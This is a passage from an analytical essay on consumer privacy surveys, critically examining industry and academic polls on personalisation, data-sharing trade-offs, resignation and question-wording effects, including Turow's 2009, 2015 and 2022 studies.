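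The advertising network McCann Worldwide reported on a survey of more than 10,000 people in eleven countries. According to Turow and colleagues, 71% worried about how much online stores knew about them, and 65% were willing to share their data "as long as they understand the benefits for them", so at least 36% were both worried and willing. McCann did not describe its survey method or break the results down by country. The editor of a trade publication interpreted the findings to mean that tracking "all comes down to the trade-off in value", but this leaves out the condition that people understand the benefits. Turow and colleagues argue instead that many people hand over data because they are resigned to losing control of it.

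The consultancy Accenture, which advises retailers on personalisation, asked consumers separately about personalised offers and about sharing their data. In its *U.S. Consumers Want More Personalized Retail Experience and Control Over Personal Information* (2015), 57% of American consumers wanted real-time promotions and offers in a shop, 20% wanted retailers to know their current location and 14% wanted to share their browsing history. At least 37% therefore wanted the promotions but did not want the retailer to know where they were.

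This resembles the acceptability gap that the Berlin team measured four years later, but Accenture's wording may exaggerate it. People can accept that a shop knows their location without wanting it to. A shop can also deliver some offers without tracking phones, for example when a customer scans a loyalty card at the till.

Accenture concluded that consumers were "conflicted" and would probably share more data if retailers presented personalisation as an exchange of value and were open about how they used it. The survey does not test that prediction, which would require showing some people a clearer explanation and comparing their answers with everyone else's. Accenture also describes its sample inconsistently. It gives the 1,000 participants' ages as between 20 and 40, but reports separate results for Baby Boomers, who were about 50 or older at the time.

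### Four surveys from 2026

Four companies ran similar surveys in 2026. Braze and Attentive sell software for sending tailored marketing messages, Usercentrics sells tools that websites use to ask visitors for consent, and Malwarebytes sells security and privacy software. Details of the Braze, Attentive and Usercentrics surveys come from news coverage, which paraphrases the questions: Lagonsin's *UK shoppers back personalisation but resist AI data* (2026), EconoTimes' *Attentive Surveys Find Demand for Relevant Messages and Data Control* and Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). Malwarebytes reported its own results in *90% of people don't trust AI with their data* (2026).

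| Sponsor | Who answered | Reported answers | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braze | 2,000 UK adults, polled by OnePoll | 70% say it matters that brands understand their preferences; 43% would not share live browsing data or AI chat history, even for more personalised offers | Brands should make the most of data they collect directly from customers |
| Attentive | 1,050 recent online shoppers in the US, UK and Australia, all subscribed to brands' marketing emails or texts | 64% find the messages too generic; 64% worry about uses of their data they do not understand | Shoppers want relevant messages and control over data |
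| Usercentrics | UK consumers | 80% would leave a service that misused their data; half would pay more for openness about data and control over AI training | Brands that act first on privacy can charge more |
| Malwarebytes | 1,235 readers of its newsletter | 90% worry about AI using their data without consent | Trust has become part of the product |

Braze's UK manager called the British results a "data standoff", in which shoppers want brands to understand them but withhold the information. As few as 13% of respondents may have given both answers, since 70% and 43% add up to 113%. Those people may want a clothes shop to learn their size and taste from past orders, but not from their conversations with a chatbot. The question about understanding preferences also focused on busy sales periods such as Black Friday, when shoppers may mainly be thinking of discounts.

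The refusal is more informative, because the question named the data and offered a benefit in return. But Lagonsin does not report how many of the other 57% agreed to share and how many were unsure, so counting them all as willing would be a mistake, as it was with Yahoo's neutral respondents.

Braze advised brands to rely on "direct, consented data", by which it meant their own records of their customers. This advice suits Braze, whose software works with such records. But customers have not necessarily consented to the use of everything a brand records. Tesco, for example, relies mainly on legitimate interests, rather than consent, as its legal basis for personalisation.

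Attentive surveyed only people who had signed up for marketing messages. This is reasonable for a retailer that wants to improve those messages, but it leaves out everyone who had refused them or since unsubscribed. Among respondents, 64% called the messages too generic. They may want more personalisation, or they may be tired of irrelevant emails and content with fewer. When asked what would make AI personalisation more acceptable, 51% chose strong privacy and security policies, 45% clearer explanations of how companies collect and use data, and 42% the ability to request deletion. The question assumes that something would, so the answers cannot show how many people reject AI personalisation outright.

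Attentive also found that 42% of its respondents, who had signed up for brands' messages, considered personalisation uncomfortable or invasive when it seemed to draw on information they had never provided. The bias in the sample makes this finding more convincing, because people who avoid marketing altogether are unlikely to be more comfortable with such personalisation. The finding is directly relevant to practices such as Tesco's purchase of estimates from Sagacity, although Attentive did not ask about any particular company.

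Usercentrics has the opposite commercial interest, since worry about data gives websites a reason to buy its tools. Asking people whether they would leave a service that "misused" their data is strongly leading, because the word implies wrongdoing. The question also doesn't define misuse, so respondents could be imagining anything from selling medical records to sending too many emails.

Half of consumers said they would pay more for openness and control, but this is only a stated preference. The company's market strategist nevertheless spoke of a premium that brands could earn, and put the share at "over half". More than half of UK consumers (56%) said they had stopped using a company's services because of privacy concerns. This is closer to behaviour, but it relies on people remembering why they left, and price or poor service may have contributed. Advanced Television does not give a time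 period for this finding or describe the sample. According to its headline, 75% call AI-driven personalisation intrusive, but that figure does not appear in the article.

A company that benefits from reporting high public concern does not necessarily overstate it. Usercentrics, which sells privacy tools, found that 61% of UK consumers were uncomfortable with companies using their personal data to train AI models. Australia's privacy regulator, which has no commercial interest in the result, found that 93% of Australians thought it unfair to use personal information for this purpose. The countries and questions differ, but the comparison gives no reason to think that Usercentrics exaggerated.

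Malwarebytes surveyed readers of its newsletter, who had already shown an interest in security and chose to respond. The company admits that its sample is "probably skewed towards the privacy conscious", but the headline still refers to "people". The headline also conflates concern about AI systems using data without consent with distrust of those systems. Someone can have that concern and still trust a particular system with data she has agreed to share. Malwarebytes then recommends several protections, including a virtual private network and its own scan for exposed personal information.

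A company could easily find a percentage to suit its argument in surveys like these. The share of worried people was 64% among Attentive's marketing subscribers, 71% among the UK adults Which? surveyed and 90% among Malwarebytes' readers. Much of the difference could come from who answered, but each survey asked about a different worry, so the figures can't show how much.

Malwarebytes also reports that 63% of its readers felt resigned to their personal data already being out there, down from 74% a year earlier. The company takes this drop as a sign that people are regaining control, but the readers who answered in 2026 may differ from those who answered in 2025. In the 2026 survey, 82% said they opt out of data collection when they can, so at least 45% both felt resigned and opted out. People can feel resigned about the data companies already hold and still try to limit further collection.

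### The demand for relevance

People do want some of what these companies sell. In Attentive's survey, 80% said that poorly matched messages made them more likely to ignore a brand. Accenture found that 82% would welcome automatic discounts at the checkout for loyalty points or coupons, and 59% would welcome promotional offers for items they were strongly considering. Surveys without a commercial sponsor also show a preference for relevance. In the Australian survey, for example, 47% preferred targeted advertisements if they had to see any.

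Demand is much weaker for personalised advertising than for discounts. YouGov's *US attitudes to personalized advertising* (March 2025) reported that one in four Americans agreed that personalised advertising was helpful for discovering products they might want to buy, while 56% were uncomfortable with companies using online behaviour to personalise advertising. The share who would welcome automatic discounts (82%) therefore doesn't measure public support for personalisation in general.

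The IAB's *Value of Targeted Ads to Consumers* (2016), a collection of polls from the online advertising industry's trade body, reports a higher figure than YouGov's. In 2014, 49% of Americans agreed that tailored advertising "is helpful because I can find the right products and services more quickly". The statement includes a reason to agree, which could explain some of the difference, but the two surveys were also eleven years apart. The figure came from the market research company GfK, and what appears to be the same survey (GfK, 2014) found that 54% of Americans disagreed that their government was doing enough to protect citizens' data.

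The IAB also highlights a poll in which only 4% named behaviourally targeted advertising as their biggest online concern. Someone who strongly objects to targeted advertising may still worry more about bank fraud, so the poll doesn't measure how many people find such advertising acceptable.

Comparisons within one survey are often more reliable than single percentages, since an unusual sample will probably shift all the answers in a similar direction. Accenture's respondents were much more willing to share their gender (65%) or age (53%) with retailers than their browsing history (14%), credit score (13%) or medical details (8%). The figures might be higher or lower in a different sample, but medical details would probably still rank below gender. A retailer could use this ranking to decide which data to avoid, even without knowing exactly how many of its own customers would object.

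Findings that go against a sponsor's interest also deserve some weight. Accenture found that 90% of consumers would limit retailers' access to certain data and stop them selling it to third parties if they could. The consultancy Bain surveyed more than 900 consumers, and two-thirds thought it should be illegal for companies to collect or use their data without prior consent. Bain told its clients that compensation could not buy customers' trust. These sponsors had little reason to exaggerate objections to data collection in general, although consultancies can profit from problems that clients need help to solve.

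## Surveys that test whether acceptance means approval

Joseph Turow, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, and various co-authors tested the advertising industry's claims in two national telephone surveys. In 2009 they asked Americans whether they wanted tailored content, and only then about the tracking behind it. In 2015 they asked whether some common exchanges of data for benefits were fair, and whether people would accept one from their own supermarket. The tradeoff claim gains support if most people who accept the exchange think it fair, but if many think it unfair, their acceptance needs another explanation.

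### Tailored advertising in 2009

In 2009, advertisers were defending behavioural targeting, the practice of tracking what people do and choosing advertisements accordingly, by arguing that Americans wanted relevant advertisements. Turow, King and colleagues tested this claim in *Americans Reject Tailored Advertising and Three Activities That Enable It* by surveying 1,000 adult internet users on randomly dialled landlines and mobiles.

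Interviewers asked respondents whether they wanted websites to tailor advertisements, discounts and news to their interests, taking the three in random order. When someone said yes to one, the interviewer asked whether it would still be OK if the tailoring came from following what they did on the same site, on other sites, or offline, for example in shops.

| Tailored content | Did not want it | Refused outright or if based on the same site | Refused outright or if based on other sites | Refused outright or if based on offline behaviour |
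|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 66% | 73% | 84% | 86% |
| Discounts | 49% | 62% | 78% | 78% |
| News | 57% | 71% | 83% | 85% |

The figures of 73% to 86% for advertisements add the people who changed their minds to the 66% who had already refused. The interviewers did not ask that 66% about these kinds of tracking, so the 86% does not measure how many people object to offline tracking in itself.

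About 34 in every 100 respondents had not refused tailored advertisements. Of those 34, 24 accepted tracking on the same site, but only 13 accepted it on other sites and 11 accepted it offline. Discounts were more popular. About 51 in 100 had not refused them, but only 18 accepted either of these wider kinds of tracking. Around two-thirds of the people who were open to the service therefore changed their minds when asked about wider tracking. This is a version of the acceptability gap, measured ten years before the Berlin team's survey.

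In response to a separate question, 12% of people said they definitely or probably would let advertisers "follow you online in an anonymous way" in return for free content, and 87% said they would not.

### Objections to the 2009 questions

Berin Szoka, writing for the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a business-friendly think tank, argued that the questions had steered people towards refusing. In CircleID's *Privacy Polls v. Real-World Trade-Offs*, he complained that the opening question mentioned no trade-off and that "tailored" was vague. He added that respondents had heard the word "follow" at least five times before the question about anonymous tracking, and that asking whether they would "allow" something implied there were reasons to refuse.

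This objection is stronger against the 87% figure than against the 66%. Szoka's count includes the follow-up questions, but people who refused every kind of tailoring never heard them. These people made up at most 49% of the sample, because only 49% refused discounts. So at least 38% of the sample refused anonymous tracking but not every kind of tailoring, and the repeated wording may have influenced many of them.

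Turow and colleagues reported a much higher figure from a survey for TRUSTe, a company that promotes privacy practices and awards websites a privacy seal. About 57% of its respondents were comfortable with advertisers using their browsing history to show relevant advertisements, provided that nobody could tie it to their name, compared with the 12% who would allow anonymous following. The difference is probably due in part to TRUSTe's use of online volunteers, but "relevant ads" also sounds much friendlier than "follow you online".

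Szoka misread some of the results. He reported that 34% accepted advertisements based on other websites and 25% accepted those based on offline behaviour. The correct figures are 13% and 11%. His figures were the shares who accepted same-site tracking when it was used for discounts and for news. He was more persuasive on the 73% who refused advertisements based on the site they were visiting. If their answers are taken literally, they also rejected the advertisements that a search engine picks to match a search, which hardly anyone regards as surveillance.

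Many of the Americans who rejected tailored advertisements in 2009 may have disliked advertising in general. In Customer Experience Matrix's *Survey Looks for Hostility to Behavioral Targeting, and Finds It* (2009), the marketing writer David Raab pointed out that the interviewers never asked whether people preferred tailored advertisements to untailored ones, so respondents may have been comparing them with no advertisements at all. The Australian survey of 2026 gives this some support. In that survey, 47% preferred targeted advertisements if they had to see any, while only 32% of Americans in 2009 said they wanted tailored ones. But dislike of advertising doesn't explain well why 49% turned down tailored discounts.

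Turow defended the wording in MediaPost's *Asking The Right Privacy Questions*. He said his team had tried to find phrases that would not scare people, and that it was testing the industry's daily claim that people want tailored advertising. The question was reasonable for that purpose, because people who want tailored advertising should be able to say so without being reminded that the alternative is worse.

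He added that people had refused the exchange in earlier surveys that did spell it out. ClickZ's *Two Thirds of U.S. Users Oppose Behaviorally Targeted Ads* describes one from 2007, which asked adults who went online at home whether they would pay for a site they valued or let it collect information about them, and 54% said they would rather look for the information offline. This partly answers Szoka, although respondents did not have to act on their answers. Szoka wanted an experiment in which people made real choices with their own money, and researchers later ran such experiments.

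The 2009 report went further than its evidence when it concluded that Americans would "shut it down" if they could vote on behavioural targeting. Its best support was that 63% wanted a law requiring advertisers to delete records of people's internet activity immediately, which would make much of the targeting impossible. But the interviewers did not ask about a ban, and Turow told ClickZ he was not calling for one.

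### The supermarket offer in 2015

For the second survey, Turow and colleagues wrote questions that included the exchange. Interviewers reached 1,506 adult internet users by telephone in February and March 2015. The response rate was only about 10%, and people who guard their information closely may have been among the most likely to hang up.

Respondents said whether they agreed that three exchanges were fair or OK:

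| Exchange | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies give me a discount and collect information about me "without my knowing it" | 8% | 91% |
| A shop gives me free Wi-Fi and monitors what I do online while I am there | 27% | 71% |
| A shop builds up a picture of me from the information it holds, to give me better service | 42% | 55% |

The first statement is loaded. The tradeoff claim covers only exchanges people make knowingly, so someone who firmly believes in such exchanges could still reject collection "without my knowing it" because she objects to the secrecy.

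Only 4% of the Americans surveyed agreed with all three statements. Turow and colleagues also averaged each person's answers on a scale from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement, and found that 21% supported tradeoffs overall. But someone who agreed with the second and third exchanges, scoring 4 for each, and strongly disagreed with secret collection, scoring 1, would average 3, the neutral point, and would not count as a supporter. The 21% is therefore probably too low as an estimate of support for open exchanges. The 42% who agreed with the third statement may be a better guide to opinion on personalisation by shops, though this is still a minority.

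In another part of the interview, respondents imagined that the supermarket they used most offered them "discounts in exchange for its collecting information about all your grocery purchases". 43% said they would accept the offer, 52% said they would refuse, and 4% said it depended.

Of the people who took the offer, 40% did not agree that it was OK for a shop to build a picture of them, so acceptance did not always mean approval. People who agreed with the statement were more likely to accept. Combining the published percentages shows that about 61% of them took the offer, compared with about 30% of everyone else. But about 17% of the whole sample accepted the offer without approving of the shop's practice, and about 16% approved without accepting. Some of this mismatch is unsurprising, because a picture of a customer includes more than a list of her groceries, and some people do not care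 about discounts.

The interviewers then told the people who had accepted what the supermarket might work out from their shopping, and asked each time whether they would still take the discount. The share of the whole sample still willing fell as follows:

| What the supermarket would infer | Still accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing specified | 43% |
| Whether you tend to buy low-fat foods | 33% |
| Whether you have children, and their ages | 27% |
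| What you might do outside work | 25% |
| When you take vacations | 22% |
| Your health or a family member's | 21% |
| Your income | 21% |
| Whether something major is happening in your life | 19% |
| Your race or ethnicity | 19% |

Only 9% accepted all these inferences. More than half of those who had agreed to the discount withdrew when the inference concerned a major life event or their ethnic background. Many people who agreed to the discount had therefore not agreed to inferences like these, some of which are a normal part of personalisation, as with Tesco's estimates of affluence.

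The size of the fall is partly due to the survey's design. It did not offer better terms to people who refused the first offer, so the percentages could only go down. Westin had taken the opposite approach in an online survey that Turow and colleagues described in 2009. At first, 59% of his respondents were uncomfortable with websites using their online activity to tailor advertisements or content. When he asked them to assume four safeguards, including an explanation of the tailoring and a choice about it, discomfort fell to 38% among the youngest adults and 54% among the oldest. People's first answers evidently depend on what they imagine the terms to be, and a researcher can shift those answers in either direction by specifying the terms.

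### Does resignation explain acceptance?

Turow and colleagues proposed that many people accept such offers because they are resigned. They counted a person as resigned if she agreed both that she wanted control over what marketers could learn about her online and that she had "come to accept" having little of it. The interviewers mixed these statements with others so that respondents would not notice the connection. Of the respondents, 84% agreed with the first statement, 65% with the second, and 58% with both.

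Since each opinion is so common, many people would hold both even if the two had nothing to do with each other. The expected overlap in that case is

$$0.84 \times 0.65 \approx 0.55.$$

The actual overlap was only about 3 points higher. This doesn't make the 58% wrong, because a person who wants control and thinks she has little is in that position whether or not the two opinions are connected. But the high figure is not evidence of a distinct state of mind. The phrase "come to accept" could also describe either someone who feels defeated or someone who has stopped minding.

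The main argument for resignation was that 57% of those who took the supermarket's offer were resigned, while only 32% supported tradeoffs on the broader measure. Turow and colleagues inferred that people who give up data are more likely to do so while resigned than after weighing costs and benefits. This is correct as a count of people, but it is a weak explanation of their choice, because resignation was about as common in the whole sample (58%) as among those who took the offer.

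A better test is to compare how often resigned people and others accepted:

$$\text{resigned: } \frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{0.58} \approx 42\% \qquad \text{others: } \frac{0.43 \times 0.43}{0.42} \approx 44\%$$

The two groups accepted at nearly the same rate. The rate was about 66% among tradeoff supporters and 37% among everyone else. Turow and colleagues reported the same pattern as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Willingness to accept the supermarket offers correlated at 0.56 with support for tradeoffs and at −0.01 with resignation. So resignation didn't help predict who would accept, but believing that exchanges are fair did, even on a measure that included the loaded statement.

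Resignation could still have had an effect that this comparison hides, because the "others" include two very different groups. About 16% of the sample did not say they wanted control, and they may have accepted readily. Another 26% wanted control but did not agree that they had lost it. If, for example, 65% of the first group accepted, then only about 31% of the second group can have done so, since the rate for the two groups combined was 44%. Resigned people, at 42%, would then be more willing to accept than others who also wanted control. The published figures do not show whether this happened. Testing it would mean comparing people who want control and think they have it with people who want control and think they don't.

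The scenario was also a poor test of resignation, because the supermarket asked permission and respondents could refuse, which most did. Someone who believes that shops will collect her data whatever she says might take the discount because refusing seems pointless, but the question implied that refusing would work. Resignation may matter more when no one asks permission. In the 2009 survey, 71% of people who thought consumers had lost all control over their information rejected tailored advertisements, compared with 60% of those who disagreed. Feeling powerless evidently did not make people want tailored advertisements more, though it might still make people tolerate them.

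The 2015 survey shows that people can accept an offer without approving of the data practice, but it does not show that resignation makes them accept.

### The same offer in 2022

*Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) put the supermarket offer to 2,014 adult internet users from a probability panel in August and September 2022, and its results differed from the earlier ones. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

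| | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted control over what marketers learn | 84% | 91% |
| Thought they had little control | 65% | 79% |
| Resigned (agreed with both) | 58% | 74% |
| Took the supermarket offer | 43% | 47% |
| Share of those taking it who were resigned | 57% | 81% |
| Overlap expected if the two opinions were unrelated | 55% | 72% |
| Acceptance among resigned people | 42% | 51% |
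| Acceptance among everyone else | 44% | 34% |

In the 2022 survey, resigned people were 17 percentage points more likely than others to accept. That gap is too large to be sampling error, so this survey gives some support to the resignation explanation, which the earlier survey did not.

Education and income could also explain the association between resignation and accepting supermarket offers. Resignation was more common among better-educated and richer people. It was 84% among those with more than a bachelor's degree, compared with 70% among those with a high school education or less. If these groups also accept such offers more often for other reasons, the association could appear even if resignation had no effect. The study did not report whether the association held among people of similar education and income.

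The reason for the rise from 58% to 74% is also unclear. In 2015 everyone answered by telephone, while in 2022 about 95% answered online. The second resignation statement changed from "come to accept" to "come to believe", and it is easier to believe that one has little control than to accept it. This could account for part of the rise. A real increase is also plausible, since the share of Australians who felt they had no choice about their data grew between 2020 and 2026.

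Approval of profiling was even less closely linked to accepting the offer in 2022 than in 2015. In 2022, 40% of people who took the offer thought it okay for a shop to create a picture of them to improve its services, compared with 39% of the whole sample. In 2015, the figures were 60% and 42%. However, the 2022 study also classed 50% of those who took the offer as believers in tradeoffs and 81% as resigned, so at least 31% were both. Both explanations can apply to the same person, since a shopper can think a discount is a fair exchange for her purchase history and still feel that she has lost control of her data in general.

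Another question came closer to testing whether people felt free to refuse. 52% agreed that they sometimes felt they would not get the discounts they wanted unless they let companies take their data. This complaint is more specific than resignation, and it fits loyalty cards well because shoppers without one often pay higher prices.

### Knowledge of data law as a condition of consent

*Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the study, argues that consent counts only if a person understands what companies do with data and what the law allows, and believes that she can decide whether to give her data up. These conditions are close to those for endorsement. Understanding the law matters because people who overestimate their legal protection also underestimate what they are giving away.

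In 2015, 38% of Americans wrongly thought that a supermarket needed their permission to sell information about their food purchases, and another 11% did not know. Someone who accepts a supermarket's discount in exchange for her data, believing that the shop can't sell it without her permission, is giving up more than she agreed to.

People have also tended to misunderstand the term "privacy policy". Many think it means that a website will not share their information without permission, when the policy may state that it does. The share of respondents who knew this belief was wrong rose from 22% in 2009 to 35% in 2015 and 44% in 2022. The wording changed slightly after the first survey, but the trend suggests that people are slowly learning what the term means.

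The 2022 results were much gloomier. On a quiz of 17 true-or-false statements, 77% of respondents got nine or fewer right, which counted as a fail. Only 5% passed the quiz and were not resigned. Turow and colleagues concluded that informed consent across a whole population "is a myth". Facebook funded the survey through an unrestricted grant, and this conclusion would not have helped its business.

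The 5% figure is too strict an estimate of how many people could consent to a particular data practice. The quiz included subjects irrelevant to a loyalty scheme, such as police use of facial recognition and the doorbell company Ring's policy on sharing recordings with the police. The pass mark was also a choice, and another 15% of people scored ten or eleven. A person can also doubt that she controls what marketers in general learn about her and still make a free decision about one shop's offer.

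The online format probably also lowered the scores. Far more people answered "don't know" online in 2022 than by telephone in 2015. For example, the share who knew that online stores may charge different prices by location fell from 63% to 38%, while "don't know" rose from 10% to 38%. People on the telephone may have guessed more, and sometimes guessed right. But the results were also poor on some questions more directly relevant to consent. Only 30% knew that the federal government does not require companies to ask internet users to opt in to tracking.

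But ignorance does not explain why people accept. In 2015, Turow and colleagues found that people who knew more about marketing practices and the law were willing to accept more of the supermarket's inferences, and were also more likely to be resigned. The link between knowledge and willingness was stronger, though, among people who were not resigned, after allowing for age, race and gender. This is some of the best evidence for the tradeoff claim in either survey, because these people understood the exchange comparatively well and did not feel powerless. It applies to only part of the public, since most people were resigned and half got six or fewer of the 13 questions right. Education may also explain some of the pattern, since the analysis did not allow for it. In the 2009 survey, knowledge of the law made no difference to whether people wanted tailored advertisements.

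### How companies may encourage resignation

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, argue that routine business practices encourage people to feel powerless, and that resignation is a rational response to those practices. On this view, someone who gives up after trying and failing to limit data collection is not being careless. The privacy paradox is also less puzzling, because people can care about privacy and still do little to protect it.

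*Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026) lists the main practices that Draper and Turow identify. Companies write complex policies that obscure what they do, offer superficial controls that distract from data collection, and emphasise convenience. For example, a website might let a visitor turn off personalised advertisements but still record what she reads. She may conclude from this that such controls are useless.

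This account is plausible, but Draper and Turow offer it as a theoretical framework, and the surveys of resignation do not test it. The surveys measure how people feel, but not which policies or settings they have encountered. Researchers could test the account directly by giving some users simple controls that actually stop data collection and checking whether they become less resigned than other users. Companies could also produce resignation unintentionally, since lawyers may write long policies out of caution.

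Other researchers study privacy cynicism, a wider attitude that combines mistrust, uncertainty and powerlessness with the view that protecting oneself is not worth the effort. *Lower cynicism, not higher literacy, promotes protective behavior*, by Respi, Gui and colleagues, used data from 3,156 Italian internet users to compare two ways education might lead people to protect their privacy, and found that being less cynical mattered but being more skilled online did not. Together with the American finding that better-informed people were more resigned, this suggests that teaching people about data collection may do little unless they also have some way to act on what they learn. However, the causation could partly run the other way, if people become less cynical after taking precautions that work.

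Cynicism about privacy protection is seldom total. *Data Capitalism and the User* (Grant, 2021) summarises a study of German internet users by Christoph Lutz, Christian Pieter Hoffmann and Giulia Ranzini, which found that people did not consider protecting their privacy entirely futile. In 2022, 46% of Americans agreed that it made no difference whether they tried to protect their data online, and 53% disagreed. Even among those who thought that trying made a difference, 73% agreed that it would be naive to think they could protect their data reliably. Many people apparently take precautions without expecting them to work very well.

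The most recent research is mostly interviews and other small studies, which can show how resignation develops but not how common it is. *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026) followed 31 Chinese smartphone users for a decade. At first they granted permissions because the apps needed them to work. They became wary when they noticed that their behaviour was being tracked, and later resigned themselves to it once AI could infer so much that profiling seemed hard to escape. The study describes their final state as exhaustion rather than indifference. If this is typical, a company whose users click "allow" year after year could not tell from the clicks that their reasons had changed.

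Some users of AI chatbots express similar resignation. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes one who wrote, "At some point, I gave up," and added that having the latest technology meant selling one's "soul/privacy". The study identifies four types of user, including the resigned and the "privacy-dismissive", who put convenience first and often criticise strict privacy rules.

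These two types are difficult to tell apart even in an interview. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, classes as resigned a participant who said "I don't really care too much" and thought their data was probably unimportant in the long run. Under Turow and colleagues' definition, that participant would be resigned only if they also wanted control, and the remark doesn't show that they did.

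People who are resigned to how companies use their data may still be willing to share it with others. The participants in *Towards democratic data agency* (2025) did not believe they controlled their personal data and had largely given up trying to secure it, but they were generally willing to share data with public institutions. They trusted those institutions to work under democratic oversight and thought they were less likely to misuse the data for profit.

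## Experiments on question wording, context and sampling

People who would share data with a public institution but not with a company can't answer a general question about data sharing without guessing which recipient it means. Experiments can show how much such details matter. Researchers write several versions of a question and randomly assign respondents to them. The groups should then differ only by chance in age, trust, knowledge and everything else, so any difference in their answers too large to be chance comes from the question. Comparing separate surveys can't isolate the question's effect. TRUSTe and Turow's team, for example, got very different results on browsing data, but they also questioned different kinds of people.

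### What a built-in reason does

YouGov randomly split British respondents into three groups and asked each group a different question about the European Convention on Human Rights, on which many people have no firm opinion. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Version | Leave | Stay | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: the UK should leave, so that it can better control who enters the country | 38% | 41% | 21% |
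| Agree or disagree: the UK should remain, so that everyone's fundamental rights have strict legal protection | 21% | 61% | 18% |
| Should the UK withdraw or stay? | 20% | 48% | 32% |

Compared with the neutral question, the first statement raised support for leaving by 18 points but lowered support for staying by only 7. The share who took neither side fell by the other 11 points. The second statement raised support for staying by 13 points and barely changed support for leaving. The reasons therefore seem to have mainly persuaded people without a settled view. Many people have probably never thought about how supermarkets sort their customers, so a statement that ties data use to better offers could win over many undecided respondents in the same way.

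The two statements offered a reason and also had a different format from the neutral question. A second experiment tested the format separately. When YouGov asked people whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, 22% agreed, and adding "or disagree" made little difference (24%). When it asked whether the government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, 17% chose "too little". The format changed the result by 5 to 7 points on this subject, much less than the effect of the reasons in the first experiment.

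Effects of that size are easy to miss. If $n_1$ people see one version and $n_2$ see the other, and shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ give some answer, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

With 600 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between 22% and 17% would be about 4.5 points, so the experiment would only just detect that 5-point difference.

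### People who agree with everything

The political scientists Seth Hill and Molly Roberts measured the habit of agreeing with any statement, called acquiescence bias or agreement bias, in 2020 with claims about American politics, as *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes. Chance decided whether a respondent saw a claim, such as that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump, or its denial. People who judge only the content should accept the claim as often as they reject the denial, so the bias is

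$$B = P(\text{accept the claim}) - P(\text{reject the denial}).$$

The bias averaged about 15 percentage points. Obscure political claims may be an extreme case, since people who don't know the answer have to guess, but the same design would work for comfort questions. For example, if 55% of one random half of a sample agree that it is acceptable for a shop to record their purchases, and 45% of the other half reject the statement that it is unacceptable, the bias is 10 points. If it is equally strong in both directions, the best estimate of acceptance is the midpoint, 50%.

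Agreement bias affects several measures in the debate over the tradeoff claim. Turow and colleagues measured both resignation and support for tradeoffs by agreement with statements, so a habit of agreeing would raise both figures and the number of respondents who appear to hold both views. On Westin's index, agreeing with all three statements gives one concerned answer and disagreeing with all three gives two, so a respondent who gives the same answer to every statement regardless of content is always classed as a pragmatist.

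The Berlin team's scale of acceptability avoids agree/disagree statements altogether, which makes agreement bias a poor explanation for the acceptability gap.

### Reminding people about privacy

Szoka complained that the 2009 survey's language had frightened people into refusing. Three Google researchers, Braunstein, Granka and Staddon, tested a similar idea in *Indirect Content Privacy Surveys* (2011). They surveyed paid online testers about eight kinds of material, including email, photos, bank records and purchase records, without asking directly about privacy. They asked how often people used the material, how disruptive losing access for two weeks would be, how likely they would be to go back for a printed copy left on a restaurant table, and how much of it they would show to close friends and family.

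Two hundred people answered each of three versions of the questionnaire. The instructions for the first described a study of how important online information sources are in daily life. The second added that many of these sources were privacy-sensitive and often targeted by online fraudsters. The third went further, telling people to keep the privacy risks of sharing in mind and repeating in two of the questions that the material might contain sensitive information.

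The strongest version clearly made people less willing to share their purchase records. The number willing to show all of them to friends and family fell from 32 of 200 to 10, and the number who would show none rose from 30 to 47. The share willing to show most or all of them fell by 41% in relative terms. A warning in the instructions alone did not measurably change willingness to share, but people who read it reported having shared material less often in the past. Since the warning can't have changed their past behaviour, they may have remembered it differently or wanted to seem careful.

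Braunstein and colleagues concluded that privacy language leads people to exaggerate their concern, and doubted that the warnings had taught anyone much, because privacy was so often in the news. But the American quizzes of 2015 and 2022 showed large gaps in what people knew, and someone who has forgotten that a purchase record can include card details may give a better-considered answer after a reminder. A question that leaves out privacy could therefore understate concern. The experiment shows that the two wordings produce different answers, but not which one is closer to what people would think on reflection.

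The comparison is also weaker than YouGov's. The three groups came from the same pool of testers but answered at least a week apart, and the paper does not describe randomly assigning people to versions. The groups differed slightly in how often they used online calendars, so they may have differed in other ways too. The question was about showing records to friends and family, which is very different from letting a retailer analyse them.

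Braunstein and colleagues recommended paying more attention to rankings than to ratings. When they ranked the material by how likely people were to go back for it, bank records came first and news last in all three versions. Rankings also depend on the method, though. Web history came third of six when other testers rated directly how private each item was, but last in a score built from the answers to the neutral version. That score partly measured how useful people found the material, and few people would miss their web history.

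Earlier questions can act as reminders, just as instructions can. People who have just answered five questions about fraud may be warier of a loyalty card than those who have answered five about saving money. In the 2009 telephone survey, more people refused tailored content once interviewers described the tracking, but being asked the same thing again may also have prompted second thoughts. Asking a random half of the sample about tracking-based advertisements from the start would have separated the two explanations. When a survey covers a list of items, researchers can shuffle the list for each person, as Braunstein and colleagues did, so that no item always benefits or suffers from its position.

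### Privacy as a matter of context

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why a general question about data has no stable answer. According to the theory, a flow of data is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which the data was given. A full description of the flow includes the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the data moves, such as consent, payment or a legal duty.

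A shopper who buys cigarettes may expect the supermarket to use its record of the purchase to keep the brand in stock and perhaps to send her a coupon. Many people would object if the supermarket passed that record to a life insurer, because the recipient and the terms would have changed, even though the information and the person were the same. Asking her how sensitive her purchase history is, without naming a recipient, would not capture this difference.

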